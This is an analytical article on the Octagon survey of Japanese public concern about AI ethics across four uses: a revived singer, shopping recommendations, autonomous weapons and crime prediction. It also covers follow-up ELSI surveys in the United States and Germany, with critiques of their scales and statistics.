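# Yuko Ikkatai's Octagon survey: how public concern about AI ethics varies with the use of AI

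## How the Octagon survey was built

The Octagon measurement is a questionnaire about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). People read a short description of one use of AI and rate how much concern it raises under each of eight themes. The eight scores make an eight-sided chart. Four researchers in Japan, Yuko Ikkatai, Tilman Hartwig, Naohiro Takanashi and Hiromi Yokoyama, devised the method and tried it in September 2020 on 1,029 members of the Japanese public. The respondents judged four uses of AI: recreating a dead singer on stage, shopping recommendations, autonomous weapons and crime prediction. *Octagon measurement*, the paper reporting the results, appeared in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* in January 2022.

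The survey asked the same people about four uses of AI. This let the team look for context-dependent risk perception, meaning that people's worry about a technology depends on what it is used for as well as on their general attitude to it. A single question about AI as a whole would be hard to answer for someone who welcomes shopping recommendations but dreads autonomous weapons. Respondents took the survey two years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they had no experience of today's chatbots.

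### Why the team wanted numbers

Ikkatai, the first author, works at Kanazawa University. Yokoyama, who led the group, is a professor at the University of Tokyo's Kavli Institute for the Physics and Mathematics of the Universe (Kavli IPMU). Their project concerns ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI). The term goes back to the Human Genome Project in the United States, which in 1990 opened a research programme on the implications of its own work. James Watson, then one of the project's leaders, declared that it should discuss such issues, and about 3% of the research budget, later 5%, went to studying them. The same four researchers describe this history in *Artificial intelligence ELSI score for science and technology* (Hartwig, Ikkatai and colleagues, 2022), which also introduces a second questionnaire, the ELSI scale.

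The group complained that many countries write guidelines on AI, but hardly anyone measures how serious an ethical problem the public considers a particular use to be. The Japanese press release from Kavli IPMU and Kanazawa University, *AI 技術に対する社会の態度を「オクタゴン測定」で数値化* (2022), presents the survey as a way to help scientists and engineers understand the ethical problems of a technology while they are still developing it, and to let countries compare public attitudes and debate the differences.

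The chart records attitudes because ethics cannot really be quantified, as the University of Tokyo conceded in its English press release, *Measuring trust in AI* (2022). A high score means that people are worried about a use of AI, and they may be wrong to worry. Hartwig hoped for a universal scale that researchers, developers and regulators could use to "measure the acceptance of specific AI applications" and act on the result. How they should respond to a bad score is a separate question, since a developer could change the product or just explain it better.

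### Eight themes from 36 guidelines

The team took its eight headings from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, where Jessica Fjeld had been collecting statements of ethical principles for AI. The statements came out "in waves" from early 2018. Fjeld noticed that they shared vocabulary but could not tell how similar they were, and felt "the need for some kind of yardstick", according to the Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020).

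In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) compared 36 documents from various countries. They identified 47 principles and grouped them under eight themes, which they called a "normative core". They also recorded where documents interpreted the same principle differently. The worries in the right-hand column below are illustrations and do not come from respondents.

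| Theme | What it asks for | What a layperson might worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | AI systems respect personal data, and people have a say in how others use it | A shop works out from my searches that I am ill |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the harm a system does, and victims can get redress | A weapon hits the wrong house and nobody takes the blame |
| Safety and security | The system works as intended and outsiders cannot tamper with it | Hackers take over a drone |
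| Transparency and explainability | People can find out where AI is at work and how it reached a result | The police treat me as a risk and cannot tell me why |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | The system does not treat some groups of people unjustly | Crime software keeps picking out my neighbourhood |
| Human control of technology | Important decisions stay open to human review | A machine opens fire and no soldier can stop it |
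| Professional responsibility | The people who build AI take care, consult those it affects and plan for long-term effects | An engineer copies a dead singer's voice without asking the family |
| Promotion of human values | AI serves human well-being and widely shared values | An imitation cheapens a real person's life and art |

The themes overlap in ordinary speech. A person who fears a malfunctioning weapon could reasonably list that fear under accountability, safety or human control, so small gaps between two themes deserve little weight. Hartwig noticed this difficulty while drafting, when many topics in AI needed far more explanation than the team had expected.

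The group chose the eight themes because it thought they sorted the ethical problems of AI well. But they are categories used by people who write guidelines, and none obviously covers a worry such as losing a job to a machine. Hartwig and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own ELSI survey, where respondents could answer only the items the researchers had prepared.

### Four scenarios on one template

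The survey presented each use of AI as a scenario of roughly a hundred words in its English version. Hartwig and colleagues print all four scenarios in Japanese and English in an appendix. They used these texts in the ELSI survey, about a week before the Octagon survey. The press release for the Octagon survey describes the same four uses and the same pattern, but identical wording has not been confirmed, and the closing question may have differed. In the appendix, the speaker ends by asking "May I continue on with this research?", while Kavli IPMU and Kanazawa University give the question as whether the speaker *should* continue this AI research. A cautious respondent might permit the research without recommending it.

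All four texts in the appendix follow the same steps:

1. The speaker begins, "I am a researcher in the field of information science."
2. The researcher describes what AI can do and what good may come of further work.
3. An objection follows.
4. The researcher points out that similar technology is already in use.
5. The researcher predicts that society will accept it.
6. The researcher asks whether to continue.

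In the singer scenario, the researcher can analyse a deceased singer's voice and behaviour and virtually bring the singer back to life. With more research, the virtual singer might perform new songs as if alive. The objection is that nobody obtained the singer's approval while the singer was alive, and that the project may harm the singer's reputation. The Japanese text uses "dignity" (尊厳) instead of "reputation", which makes the objection more serious for Japanese readers. The researcher adds that revived singers already appear on television and that their new songs are on sale, and predicts that audiences will come to enjoy and accept them.

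In the shopping scenario, AI predicts a customer's tastes from purchase histories and keyword searches. The modest benefit is that customers may find products they like simply by opening a website, but companies may also steer people's behaviour and preferences without their knowledge. Many companies already use the technique, and the researcher expects AI marketing to become more widely accepted and strongly support the economy. Hartwig and colleagues also mention in the body of their paper that companies sell customers' data, often without explicit consent. The scenario leaves that out, so respondents read a milder account of the practice than the team gives.

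The weapons scenario concerns unmanned weapons that can act autonomously. They could reduce casualties by replacing human combatants in dangerous operations, and the researcher considers it another advantage that they might attack "with greater deadly force" than human soldiers. The objections are that it may be unethical for AI to kill people and that it is unclear who would be legally liable for a malfunction. Many unmanned weapons are already on battlefields. The researcher believes that society will accept their usefulness and that the weapons will serve the national interest. One of the team's sources for the scenario was a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, in which many AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

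In the crime prediction scenario, AI analyses people's past activities through credit card databases and security cameras, and may predict crimes such as theft and murder more precisely. Further research could prevent crimes and "limit the activities of people that are more likely to commit a crime". The objection is that this would use people's personal information to monitor them and restrict their rights because of a prediction. AI already analyses personal histories for marketing, and the researcher predicts that people will accept technology that intrudes further on their privacy because it will help to keep society safe. The team had some reason to expect support for this, since Hartwig and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 70% of Japanese people favoured using AI to predict signs of crime from surveillance images and witnesses' reports.

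The template is slanted towards approval. It gives a benefit, a precedent and a forecast in favour of continuing, but only one passage of objections, and the speaker is a researcher with a stake in the answer. Every scenario has this slant, so it should affect the overall level of concern more than the comparison between uses. Respondents also judged whether *research* should continue, which is easier to approve than a police force buying the result.

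In its English press release, the University of Tokyo loosely called the scenario about a revived singer "AI-generated art" and the one about shopping recommendations "customer service AI". Readers today will probably take "AI-generated art" to mean image generators, which the survey did not ask about.

### The Misora Hibari case

The singer scenario is based on a real event. Misora Hibari recorded more than 1,500 songs in a career of over forty years and died in 1989. For the thirtieth anniversary of her death, the Japanese public broadcaster NHK set out to show her performing a new song. Yamaha (2019) created the voice by training its VOCALOID:AI software on recordings of her singing and speech, using deep learning, a technique that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Many of the recordings included instruments, so Yamaha first suppressed the accompaniment. The trained software could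 then sing a new melody with her tone and mannerisms, while 3D video reproduced her appearance.

NHK broadcast the result on 29 September 2019. The Yamaha engineers 大道 and 久湊 report in *ヤマハのAI歌声合成* that a CD and an appearance on *Kohaku Uta Gassen*, NHK's New Year's Eve song contest, followed in December. These are evidently the new songs and television appearances that the researcher in the scenario mentions.

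The two broadcasts were received differently, as the NHK producer Yuji Inoue told a panel of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in 2020. After the September programme, Twitter users wrote "Marvelous" and "Thrilled". After the New Year's Eve show, complaints of "Blasphemy", "Discomfort" and "Money" increased. The technology had not changed in those three months, but the setting had, and probably the audience too. Tweets are a poor sample of public opinion, so this is at most a hint that context matters. The Japan Times (2020) reported unease that the replica sang a song Misora had no say in and gave messages she might not have liked. Misora had also quarrelled with NHK, which left her out of the 1973 contest. She mostly kept away from the broadcaster afterwards, so the new performance suggested a reconciliation that had never fully taken place.

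Misora's family cooperated with the project. The scenario includes the singer's lack of approval but nothing about relatives, so respondents judged a case with weaker consent than the real one. The panel discussed this point at some length and thought that developers should ask the bereaved family as a courtesy where they easily can, though consent may sometimes be unnecessary. The panel's moderator, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, also commented on the team's scenario drafts.

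Ikkatai and Yokoyama later returned to the case in *AI 美空ひばりは人々にいかに経験されたか* (Ikeya, Ikkatai and Yokoyama, 2023), which analysed newspaper contributions and posts on Togetter, a site that gathers tweets on a topic. Feeling close to Misora led some people to welcome the reunion and others to reject the replica. An average score for the singer scenario can hide such a split.

### Respondents and procedure

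The team surveyed 1,029 people through a web survey company from 10 to 14 September 2020. The 510 women and 519 men were in their 20s to 60s, in proportions that matched the Japanese population, according to Kavli IPMU and Kanazawa University. A web sample matched in this way is still not random, and this one left out everyone aged 70 or over, a large group in Japan. Hartwig and colleagues, whose ELSI survey had the same upper age limit, recommend including older people in future.

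Each respondent gave 32 ratings, one for each of the eight themes in each of the four scenarios. The ratings used a five-point scale of how much more care the use of AI needs. Respondents also gave their age, gender, occupation and education, and answered questions about their interest in science and technology and their knowledge of AI.

The ELSI paper includes the team's questions on interest and knowledge, and the Octagon survey probably used the same or similar ones. To measure interest, the team asked people how interested they were in science and technology, whether they looked for information about it, and whether they could find and understand that information. The team then used a method from the Australian state of Victoria to sort them into three groups, with high, potential or low interest. To measure knowledge, the team used three multiple-choice questions about what AI is, what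 it can do "as of today", and who develops it. The right answer to the second was evidently that AI "understands and interprets human languages". The wrong answers were that it makes moral decisions on its own, that it has free will, and that it "develops software on its own". The last of these is hard to mark wrong now that coding agents exist, so a good score shows knowledge of AI as it stood in 2020.

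## What Japanese respondents said about each use of AI

### The answer scale

Kavli IPMU and Kanazawa University list the five answers that respondents could choose from for each theme. In English they are roughly:

1. Fine as it is
2. Somewhat more consideration needed than now
3. Considerably more
4. Very much more
5. Extremely more

The team treats a higher number as a more serious ethical problem, but strictly speaking, it measures how far a respondent thinks the care given to a use of AI falls short of the care it should get. Two people who value privacy equally could therefore choose opposite ends of the scale. One might tick 1 because she thinks the law already stops shops from abusing purchase histories, while the other ticks 5 because he thinks shops do as they please.

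A low score therefore doesn't mean that people find a theme unimportant. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), a study of the German public, describes the Octagon results as attitudes towards "the importance of ethical AI design", but the answer options don't support that reading. "Weighting" is also a loose word for what respondents did, because they could tick 5 for all eight themes without having to trade one, such as privacy, against another, such as safety. To measure weighting, the team would have had to ask respondents to rank the themes or divide a hundred points among them.

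The baseline, "now", probably varied between scenarios. Most respondents would have known online shopping from experience, but few can have known how careful armies are with autonomous weapons, so they must have largely guessed at current practice there.

The scale also has no option for people who think there is too much caution, while four of its five options are for people who want more care. Someone who thinks privacy rules are holding back useful crime prediction can only choose 1, the same answer as someone who is content with things as they are.

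The middle option isn't neutral either, since 3 already means that considerably more care is needed. This could matter a good deal in Japan. Hartwig and colleagues report that Japanese respondents chose the neutral midpoint for 36% of their answers in the team's ELSI survey, which used seven-point scales. Someone who habitually chooses the midpoint would look fairly worried in the Octagon survey. The habit should distort comparisons between uses of AI less, because the same person would apply it to all four scenarios.

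### Weapons and the other three uses

Autonomous weapons worried people most. Respondents gave them high scores on all eight themes except privacy. Yokoyama told the University of Tokyo that she had expected much more scepticism about weapons than about the other three uses.

The published summaries contain little about the other scenarios. Ikkatai and colleagues report in their abstract that agreement with using AI varied by scenario, but their only example is weapons. The two press releases give no averages in words or in a table, only a chart. These accounts therefore don't give the mean scores on each theme for the singer, shopping and crime prediction, or how far weapons scored above them. It is also unclear whether the privacy score for weapons was low or just ordinary.

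The ELSI survey fills part of this gap. In early September 2020, Hartwig and colleagues asked 1,108 people in Japan about the same four uses of AI. Respondents said whether they agreed with the research and rated it on twelve other items. The table gives the Japanese averages for six of the thirteen questions. On each, 1 is the most favourable, 4 is neutral and 7 is the least favourable.

| ELSI item (7 = least favourable) | Singer | Shopping | Weapons | Crime prediction |
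|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree with the research | 4.08 | 3.85 | 4.84 | 4.10 |
| Not fair | 4.01 | 3.87 | 4.53 | 4.04 |
| Ethically incorrect | 4.25 | 3.97 | 4.81 | 4.16 |
| Negative impact on the future | 3.90 | 3.71 | 4.76 | 3.87 |
| Insufficient transparency | 4.27 | 4.37 | 4.97 | 4.56 |
| Insufficient policies and laws | 4.46 | 4.43 | 5.09 | 4.68 |

These answers come from a different questionnaire, so they can't replace the missing Octagon scores. They do agree with the Octagon survey about weapons, which respondents rated worst on all thirteen questions. When asked whether they agreed with the research, respondents averaged 4.84 for weapons, less than one point on the unfavourable side of neutral. That is far from general rejection, although an average can hide strong feelings in both directions.

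Shopping was the only use with an average on the agreeing side. People expected it to do some good in future, but they were less happy with how openly companies use it and with the laws that cover it. The imitation singer and crime prediction scored almost the same on agreement (4.08 and 4.10), but people seem to have had somewhat different reasons. Crime prediction did worse on transparency and law. The singer did slightly worse on ethics, but the difference of 0.09 points is too small to draw conclusions from. Such differences are the main reason to ask several questions about each use, since anyone looking only at agreement would conclude that Japanese people felt the same about an imitation singer and a system for predicting murders.

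### Privacy and the wording of the scenarios

The privacy exception may have arisen because some respondents repeated concerns from the scenario they had just read. The weapons scenario described machines killing people and unsettled legal liability for a malfunction, but it didn't mention personal data. The shopping and crime prediction scenarios were entirely about personal data.

This assumes that the Octagon survey used the ELSI texts or close variants. Kanazawa University's *「AI の ELSI セグメント」の提案* (2022), a press release on a later survey, makes that more plausible because it describes the four as the dilemma scenarios the team had used in its previous research.

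Much of the weapons result fits the idea that respondents were repeating concerns raised in the scenario. Killing bears on human values, legal liability on accountability, a malfunction on safety, and autonomous action on human control, and respondents scored all four themes high. But they also scored fairness and transparency high, although the scenario mentions neither discrimination nor opaque algorithms. If they had only been repeating the text, they should have scored those two themes lower, as they did privacy.

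The Japanese averages in the ELSI survey give mixed evidence on whether the scenarios' wording influenced the answers. Shopping scored more favourably than the singer on twelve of the thirteen questions. It did worse only on transparency, and the shopping scenario is the one in which companies steer customers without their knowledge. The transparency score seems to echo that description, although the difference is only 0.10 and it really is hard for customers to see how recommendation systems work.

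The answers about policies and laws, and about the impact on the future, suggest however that respondents brought some views of their own. Only the weapons scenario raises legal liability, so if respondents had just been echoing the scenarios, weapons should have had their largest lead on the question about policies and laws. Their lead over the next-worst use was just 0.41 there, tied with transparency for the smallest, though the restricted rights in the crime prediction scenario may have narrowed the gap. The largest lead, 0.86, was on the impact on the future, even though the researcher in the weapons scenario is optimistic and predicts that the weapons will serve the national interest.

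They may also have formed one general feeling about each use and answered every question according to it. In the ELSI survey, which covered the United States as well as Japan, answers to each of the twelve items correlated strongly with the total score for the scenario, at 0.77 to 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the same is true of the Octagon answers, the seven high scores for weapons partly reflect a single strong dislike of that use. The privacy exception would then be more interesting, because it is the one place where respondents made a distinction.

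Respondents may have been right to treat privacy as less of a concern in the weapons scenario, since a person facing a machine that kills has more urgent worries than personal data. But an autonomous weapon could pick out its targets by their faces or phone records, and a respondent who thought of that might have scored privacy very differently. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving half the respondents the original weapons scenario and the other half a version with one added sentence about facial recognition. If the privacy score were much higher in the second group, much of the exception would have arisen because the original scenario didn't mention facial recognition. Removing the sentence about legal liability would test its effect on the accountability score in the same way.

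Ikkatai and colleagues caution that researchers need to explain the eight themes carefully to participants. Someone unsure what "accountability" or "professional responsibility" covers will most likely rely on the wording of the scenario or a general feeling about the technology, so poor explanations would strengthen both of the effects described above. The number of questions may also be a problem. By September 2022, Kanazawa University was describing eight items per scenario as relatively many and giving this as one reason the group had looked for other scales.

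### Age, gender and knowledge

Older respondents were more worried than younger ones in all four scenarios. Women were more worried than men, and people who knew more about AI were more worried than people who knew less, but only in some scenarios or on some themes.

Summaries of the survey can easily leave out that qualification. In their release, Kavli IPMU and Kanazawa University first list all three tendencies as if they were equally general, and qualify two of them only later. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, keeps the distinction. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* adds that interest in science and technology was also related to the answers in some scenarios.

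The restriction matters because the team could compare men and women on each of the 32 ratings, and could make another 32 comparisons by knowledge. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, one or two differences in each set would be expected by chance. A difference between men and women on two ratings would therefore be very weak evidence that their views differ, while a difference on twenty would be strong evidence. Neither the abstract nor the press releases give the number of ratings that differed or the size of the differences. The age result is much less likely to be due to chance, since it appeared in every scenario.

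Yokoyama found the overall pattern surprising. Earlier studies of other technologies had found that women, older people and those with more knowledge see more risk, she told the University of Tokyo, but she had expected AI to be different "given how commonplace AI has become". Her reasoning fits shopping recommendations much better than autonomous weapons, which hardly any respondents can have come across. Comparing the gaps between groups in the shopping and weapons scenarios would be a fair test of whether familiarity narrows them.

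Hartwig and colleagues, who also found age to be a strong predictor in their ELSI survey, suggest that older people worry more because they grew up with less exposure to AI and are more sceptical than young people who use it every day. Their data support this only modestly. Japanese respondents aged 50 or over did spend less time on computers than average, 2.6 hours a day against 3.1 for all ages, but hours of computer use predicted people's answers far less well than age did. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because the method they used can hide the influence of one factor when it is correlated with another. A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether people grow more cautious as they age or whether this generation was always more cautious.

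Hartwig and colleagues propose that knowledge matters because the benefits of AI are obvious to most people while the drawbacks are subtle. To worry about biased data, for instance, a person has to know that AI systems learn from data. The idea is reasonable, but a three-question quiz is a crude way to test it. In the ELSI survey, 545 of the 1,108 Japanese respondents answered all three questions correctly. If the Octagon respondents took the same quiz and did about as well, "people who knew more about AI" were roughly the better-informed half of the public, and the result doesn't measure what experts think.

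Careless answering could produce the same pattern. A respondent who rushes through a web survey will probably fail the quiz and may also tick the first option for every question. On the Octagon scale the first option is "fine as it is", so that person would appear in the data as someone who knows little about AI and has no worries about it.

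## Follow-up surveys in Japan and abroad

The team also used its four scenarios in the United States and Germany, but asked respondents to rate ethical, legal and social issues instead of the eight themes. Kanazawa University explains the change partly by saying that the themes came from AI guidelines, so they don't necessarily suit other new technologies. For example, a question about human control is much less relevant to a new vaccine than to an autonomous weapon.

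The first of these surveys took place shortly before the Octagon survey, so its questions can't have been a reaction to the Octagon results.

### The ELSI scale

Hartwig and colleagues adapted their questionnaire from a scale that Reidenbach and Robin had developed for business ethics around 1990. That scale asks people to judge business dilemmas on eight items, such as whether the conduct is fair, whether tradition accepts it and whether it breaks an unspoken promise. The team turned these into twelve items about AI research, four of each kind:

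- **Ethical:** whether the research is fair, makes sense, is ethically correct and will have a positive impact on the future.
- **Social:** how favourable it is from a cultural, traditional, religious and public perspective.
- **Legal:** whether the explanation to society, the explanation to individuals, the transparency, and the policies and laws are sufficient.

Respondents rated each item from 1 (most favourable) to 7 (least favourable). They also answered the question "Do you agree or disagree with this research?" on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 7 (strong disagreement).

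"Legal" is a loose name for the last group, because only one of its four items mentions law. The scale also has no item for privacy, safety or human control, all of which the Octagon covers. Someone who objects to crime prediction only because it uses credit card records would have to express that objection indirectly, perhaps by calling the research ethically incorrect.

### Japan and the United States in 2020

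Besides the 1,108 people in Japan, the survey covered 1,063 in the United States, from 7 to 15 September. Their average answers to the agreement question were as follows.

| Agreement (7 = strongly disagree) | Singer | Shopping | Weapons | Crime prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.08 | 3.85 | 4.84 | 4.10 |
| United States | 4.17 | 3.68 | 3.92 | 4.31 |
| Japan minus US | −0.09 | +0.17 | +0.92 | −0.21 |

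Weapons drew the most opposition in Japan, while crime prediction drew the most in the United States. Americans leaned slightly toward agreement on weapons and objected more to the imitation singer.

The contrast is starker on the other twelve items. Japanese respondents rated weapons worst on all twelve, while Americans rated them second best on all twelve, after shopping. A general national habit, such as ticking higher numbers, couldn't produce this difference, because it would shift the ratings of all four uses together without changing their order.

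Americans disagreed with crime prediction more than Japanese respondents did, yet on average they rated it more favorably on all twelve specific items. Their averages on those items ranged from 3.49 to 4.12, all below the 4.31 for disagreement. The twelve items may therefore have left out something that bothered Americans about the idea. Privacy is an obvious candidate, though the survey can't confirm it.

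Both the kind and the amount of concern varied with the use. Japanese respondents thought shopping recommendations were fair and sensible (3.71, on the favourable side of the midpoint of 4). Besides transparency and law, they were concerned about the explanation given to society (4.20) and to individuals (4.34). Americans had a different concern about the singer. They thought the research made sense (3.68) but rated it slightly unfavourably for ethics (4.18) and religion (4.17).

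A later survey of the Japanese population, *Emotional AI in education and toys*, found a similar difference between two uses of AI that reads people's emotions. People who worried about privacy viewed the technology less favourably in both schools and toys, while those who worried about autonomy viewed it less favourably only in schools.

### Which differences are larger than chance

Hartwig and colleagues write that none of the differences between the two countries is statistically significant. This is misleading, because they compared each gap with the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary around the average. A gap smaller than the standard deviation means that answers from the two countries overlap a good deal. Many Japanese respondents, for example, were surely keener on autonomous weapons than the average American. But the difference between the two averages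 can still be statistically significant.

The usual test compares the gap with its standard error, which measures how far the gap would wander by luck if the team drew new samples of the same size. With a standard deviation *s* in both countries, the standard error is

*s* × √(1/1108 + 1/1063) ≈ 0.043 × *s*.

On a scale from 1 to 7, *s* can't exceed about 3, which it reaches only if half the respondents tick 1 and the other half tick 7. The standard error is therefore at most about 0.13, and the weapons gap of 0.92 is seven times that size. Even in this worst case, a gap above roughly 0.25 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Of the 52 gaps (13 questions for each of four uses), 36 are that large, including all 13 for weapons.

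The gap of 0.21 on crime prediction is too small to rule out chance in the worst case, but it is probably real too. If people had spread their answers evenly over all seven options, *s* would be 2 and the standard error about 0.09, so the gap would be more than twice the standard error. The singer gap of 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

These comparisons treat the two web panels as random samples, which they weren't. Hartwig and colleagues say that the samples match each population by age, gender and location, but they counted 136 respondents from Hokkaido and only 66 from Tokyo, which has more than twice as many inhabitants. City dwellers are under-represented in the Japanese sample. This alone is unlikely to have moved the weapons average by almost a point, but it could have affected the small gaps.

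The comparison is also complicated by neutral answers, which made up 36% of Japanese responses and only 20% of American ones. Extra neutral answers pull an average towards 4, the midpoint, so respondents who like a technology look less keen on it. If Americans had chosen 4 as often as Japanese respondents did, with the extra neutral answers coming evenly from all the others, their shopping average would have risen from 3.68 to about 3.74, just over a third of the way to Japan's 3.85. Their weapons average would have moved by only 0.02. The difference in neutral answers can therefore explain part of the small gaps between the countries, but almost none of the large gap on weapons.

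### Why the countries disagreed about weapons

Averaged over all thirteen questions, Japanese respondents were 1.14 points more negative than Americans about weapons. The gap was 0.55 points for shopping and 0.27 each for the singer and crime prediction. A good explanation of these differences therefore has to focus mostly on attitudes to weapons rather than to AI.

Hartwig and colleagues suggest Japan's pacifist constitution as an explanation, in which the Japanese people "forever renounce war as a sovereign right of the nation". They contrast it with the American record of intervening in other countries and argue that autonomous weapons could benefit American society more directly. This explanation fits well with both the pattern and the wording of the scenario, in which a researcher predicts that the weapons will serve the national interest. That phrase may sound quite different in a country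 that has renounced war.

The survey didn't ask about the constitution or the armed forces, so the explanation remains a guess. The team recorded which party each respondent supported but didn't use this to predict answers. An easy first test would be to compare supporters of Japanese parties that want to revise the constitution with supporters of those that don't.

The team also suggests that Japan's ageing population may be less receptive to new technology. That can't explain the gap in this survey, because the two samples had almost the same average age, 44.8 years in Japan and 44.4 in the United States.

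Attitudes to such weapons may also depend on what people learn about a particular operation. *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems* (Arai and Matsumoto, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with scenarios that described military operations and their outcomes. The researchers expected autonomous weapons to be less likely to be used, but found the opposite tendency. The average of 4.84 for a short text about research is therefore a poor guide to what the same people would think of a specific mission.

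In a 2020 Pew Research Center study cited by Hartwig and colleagues, 65% of people in Japan, but only 44% in the United States, said that AI had mostly been good for society. The order of the two countries was reversed in the ELSI survey, but that survey asked about four troubling cases instead of AI as a whole, so it does not show that Japanese people dislike AI more than Americans do. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* reports that Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their lives or society, in contrast with people in China and, in some respects, South Korea. Attitudes in Japan were slightly less pessimistic in 2025 than in 2022.

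### Personal characteristics and general attitudes

Hartwig and colleagues used decision trees to find out which personal characteristics predicted people's answers. A decision tree splits people into smaller and smaller groups, for example by country (Japan or the United States) and then by age (over or under 45). At each step the computer picks the split that best separates favourable from unfavourable answers. The team trained 52 trees, one for each question on each use. They kept only clear answers (1 or 2 and 6 or 7), which removed about 60% of the sample, and checked that this didn't affect the results.

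One of the trees predicted whether people rated weapons research as favourable or unfavourable from a public perspective. It started with 417 favourable and 475 unfavourable answers and first split them by country. Japan had 71 favourable and 282 unfavourable answers, while the United States had 346 and 193. The split reduced entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when two answers are equally common and 0 when everybody agrees, from 0.997 to 0.855. The difference, 0.142, was credited to country.

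The team added up these credits over all the trees, giving accurate trees more weight, and scaled the total to 100%. Country received 30.7%, age 29.5% and the AI quiz 18.0%. Occupation came fourth at 6.5%, and gender received 0.7%.

The 30.7% for country is its share of the total importance assigned to eleven personal characteristics, not the share of variation in opinions about AI that it explains. The ranking can't show how much the use of AI matters, because the team built each tree from responses to a single scenario. As a rough comparison, average agreement within Japan differed by 0.99 points between shopping and weapons, slightly more than the 0.92-point difference between Japan and the United States on weapons.

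Within each scenario, scores on each item correlated strongly with the total score (0.77 to 0.92), though these correlations are a little inflated because each item is part of the total. Even so, the twelve items mostly measure one overall judgement of each use of AI, with smaller differences in emphasis between items.

The link between scenarios was weaker. The team correlated each person's answers to the same question across the four scenarios. The correlations in the paper's table range from 0.51 to 0.74, although the text gives the lower end as 0.58. Squaring the table's figures shows that answers on any two scenarios share between about a quarter and just over half of their variation. Hartwig and colleagues conclude that no general attitude to AI research ethics can be carried over from one scenario to all the others. They are right if they mean that one scenario can't represent all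 four, but the correlations also show that some people are fairly consistently more critical than others, or at least consistently tick higher numbers.

Opinions on policies and laws carried over most (0.70 to 0.74), and opinions on whether the research makes sense carried over much less (0.52 to 0.55). This is plausible because a person who distrusts lawmakers will probably distrust them on every technology, but can find one use of AI sensible and another foolish.

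### Three questions in three countries

The high correlations meant the team could ask far fewer questions. Hartwig and colleagues trained more decision trees to predict each answer from a person's other 51 answers. The most useful items were whether the research is ethically correct, how favourable it is from a traditional perspective, and whether policies and laws are sufficient. As a check, the team tested how well every set of three questions predicted the other ten. The best sets tended to include one question from each of the ethical, social and legal groups.

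The short scale keeps those three items, so it is quick to answer but less detailed. Its "social" concerns are based on answers about tradition, which the researchers interpret as a sign of how open people are to new technology. A respondent could easily take the question more literally, for example as asking whether a country has a tradition of shopping recommendations.

In June 2021 the team put the three questions to 1,075 people in Japan, 1,095 in the United States and 1,086 in Germany, all aged 20 to 69. The same four researchers published the results in September 2022 as *Segmentation of ethics, legal, and social issues (ELSI) related to AI*. A further survey, published in 2024, added South Korea and examined how attitudes to AI relate to people's awareness of diversity.

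The researchers plotted the 2021 answers on three axes, one for each question, and divided them into four groups. One group was positive throughout and another negative throughout. The other two differed mainly over whether the law was a problem. Someone who finds crime prediction acceptable in principle but thinks no law restrains the police would be close to the group worried about law. A developer could address that person's concern with better rules or a clearer account of existing ones, but neither would do much to reassure someone who thinks the whole idea is wrong. Hartwig called the perception of legal issues the "most distinctive feature" of the results and said it held in all three countries.

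The four groups are a convenient way to describe the answers, but they may not be natural types of people. Grouping methods will divide even data with no natural gaps, and people near the border between two groups may have more in common with those just across it than with the rest of their own group.

Kanazawa University summarises the concerns that stood out in each country as follows. A blank means that the university mentions no concern there, though people may still have had some.

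| Use of AI | Japan | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | | Ethical, social | Ethical, social |
| Shopping | Legal | | Ethical |
| Weapons | Ethical, social, legal | | Ethical |
| Crime prediction | | Ethical, social, legal | |

Older people were again more concerned overall. People who knew more about AI were concerned about the law in particular. This is more specific than the Octagon finding that people who knew more were more worried in some scenarios or on some themes.

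Germans shared the ethical concern about weapons but don't live under Japan's constitution, so the constitution can't be the only source of such concern. Both countries were defeated in the Second World War, and the memory of that may matter more than any legal text. But only Japan also stood out on the social and legal questions, so something particular to Japan may still help explain the weapons gap.

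The published accounts disagree about crime prediction. According to the opening summary of the English press release, Asia Research News' *Researchers develop a new way to see how people feel*, Japanese people tended to worry more about AI that fights crime. But later in the same release, and in the Japanese release, Americans are the most concerned about that use on all three questions. In the paper's abstract, the most striking difference is over weapons. The opening summary is therefore most likely a mistake, perhaps because somebody confused crime prediction with weapons.

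The American result needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with the 2020 survey. When that survey asked about crime prediction, Japanese and American respondents were too close on ethics and tradition to separate reliably, and Japanese respondents were clearly more worried about policies and laws (4.68 against 4.09). Either American opinion changed a great deal in nine months or the difference comes from how the team analysed the answers, for instance by adjusting for age and knowledge of AI. The weapons result is much more reliable, since Japanese respondents stood out in both surveys.

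## Whether the differences come from the context of use

The Octagon survey gives good evidence that people in Japan judged some uses of AI more harshly than others. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* draws the stronger conclusion that attitudes to AI ethics are "context-dependent". That wording suggests that something about the circumstances, such as who runs the system or what it can do to people, causes the difference, but four average scores can't identify that cause.

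### What four texts can separate

The same people judged all four uses, so differences between respondents can't explain the gaps between the averages. The correlations in the ELSI survey suggest that concern depends on both a person's disposition and the use of AI. Someone can be more anxious than their neighbours about every use and still think weapons much worse than shopping recommendations.

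The scenarios differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what explains the differences in concern. The obvious possible explanation is who operates the AI. The table shows five of the ways the scenarios differ, and its row on experience is an estimate.

| | Singer | Shopping | Weapons | Crime prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | Damaged reputation | Manipulated tastes | Death | Restricted rights |
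| Who suffers it | A dead artist | Customers | People under attack | Anyone the system flags |
| Likely operator | Broadcaster or record company | Shops | Armed forces | Police |
| Public experience in 2020 | Some, on television | Daily | Almost none | Little |
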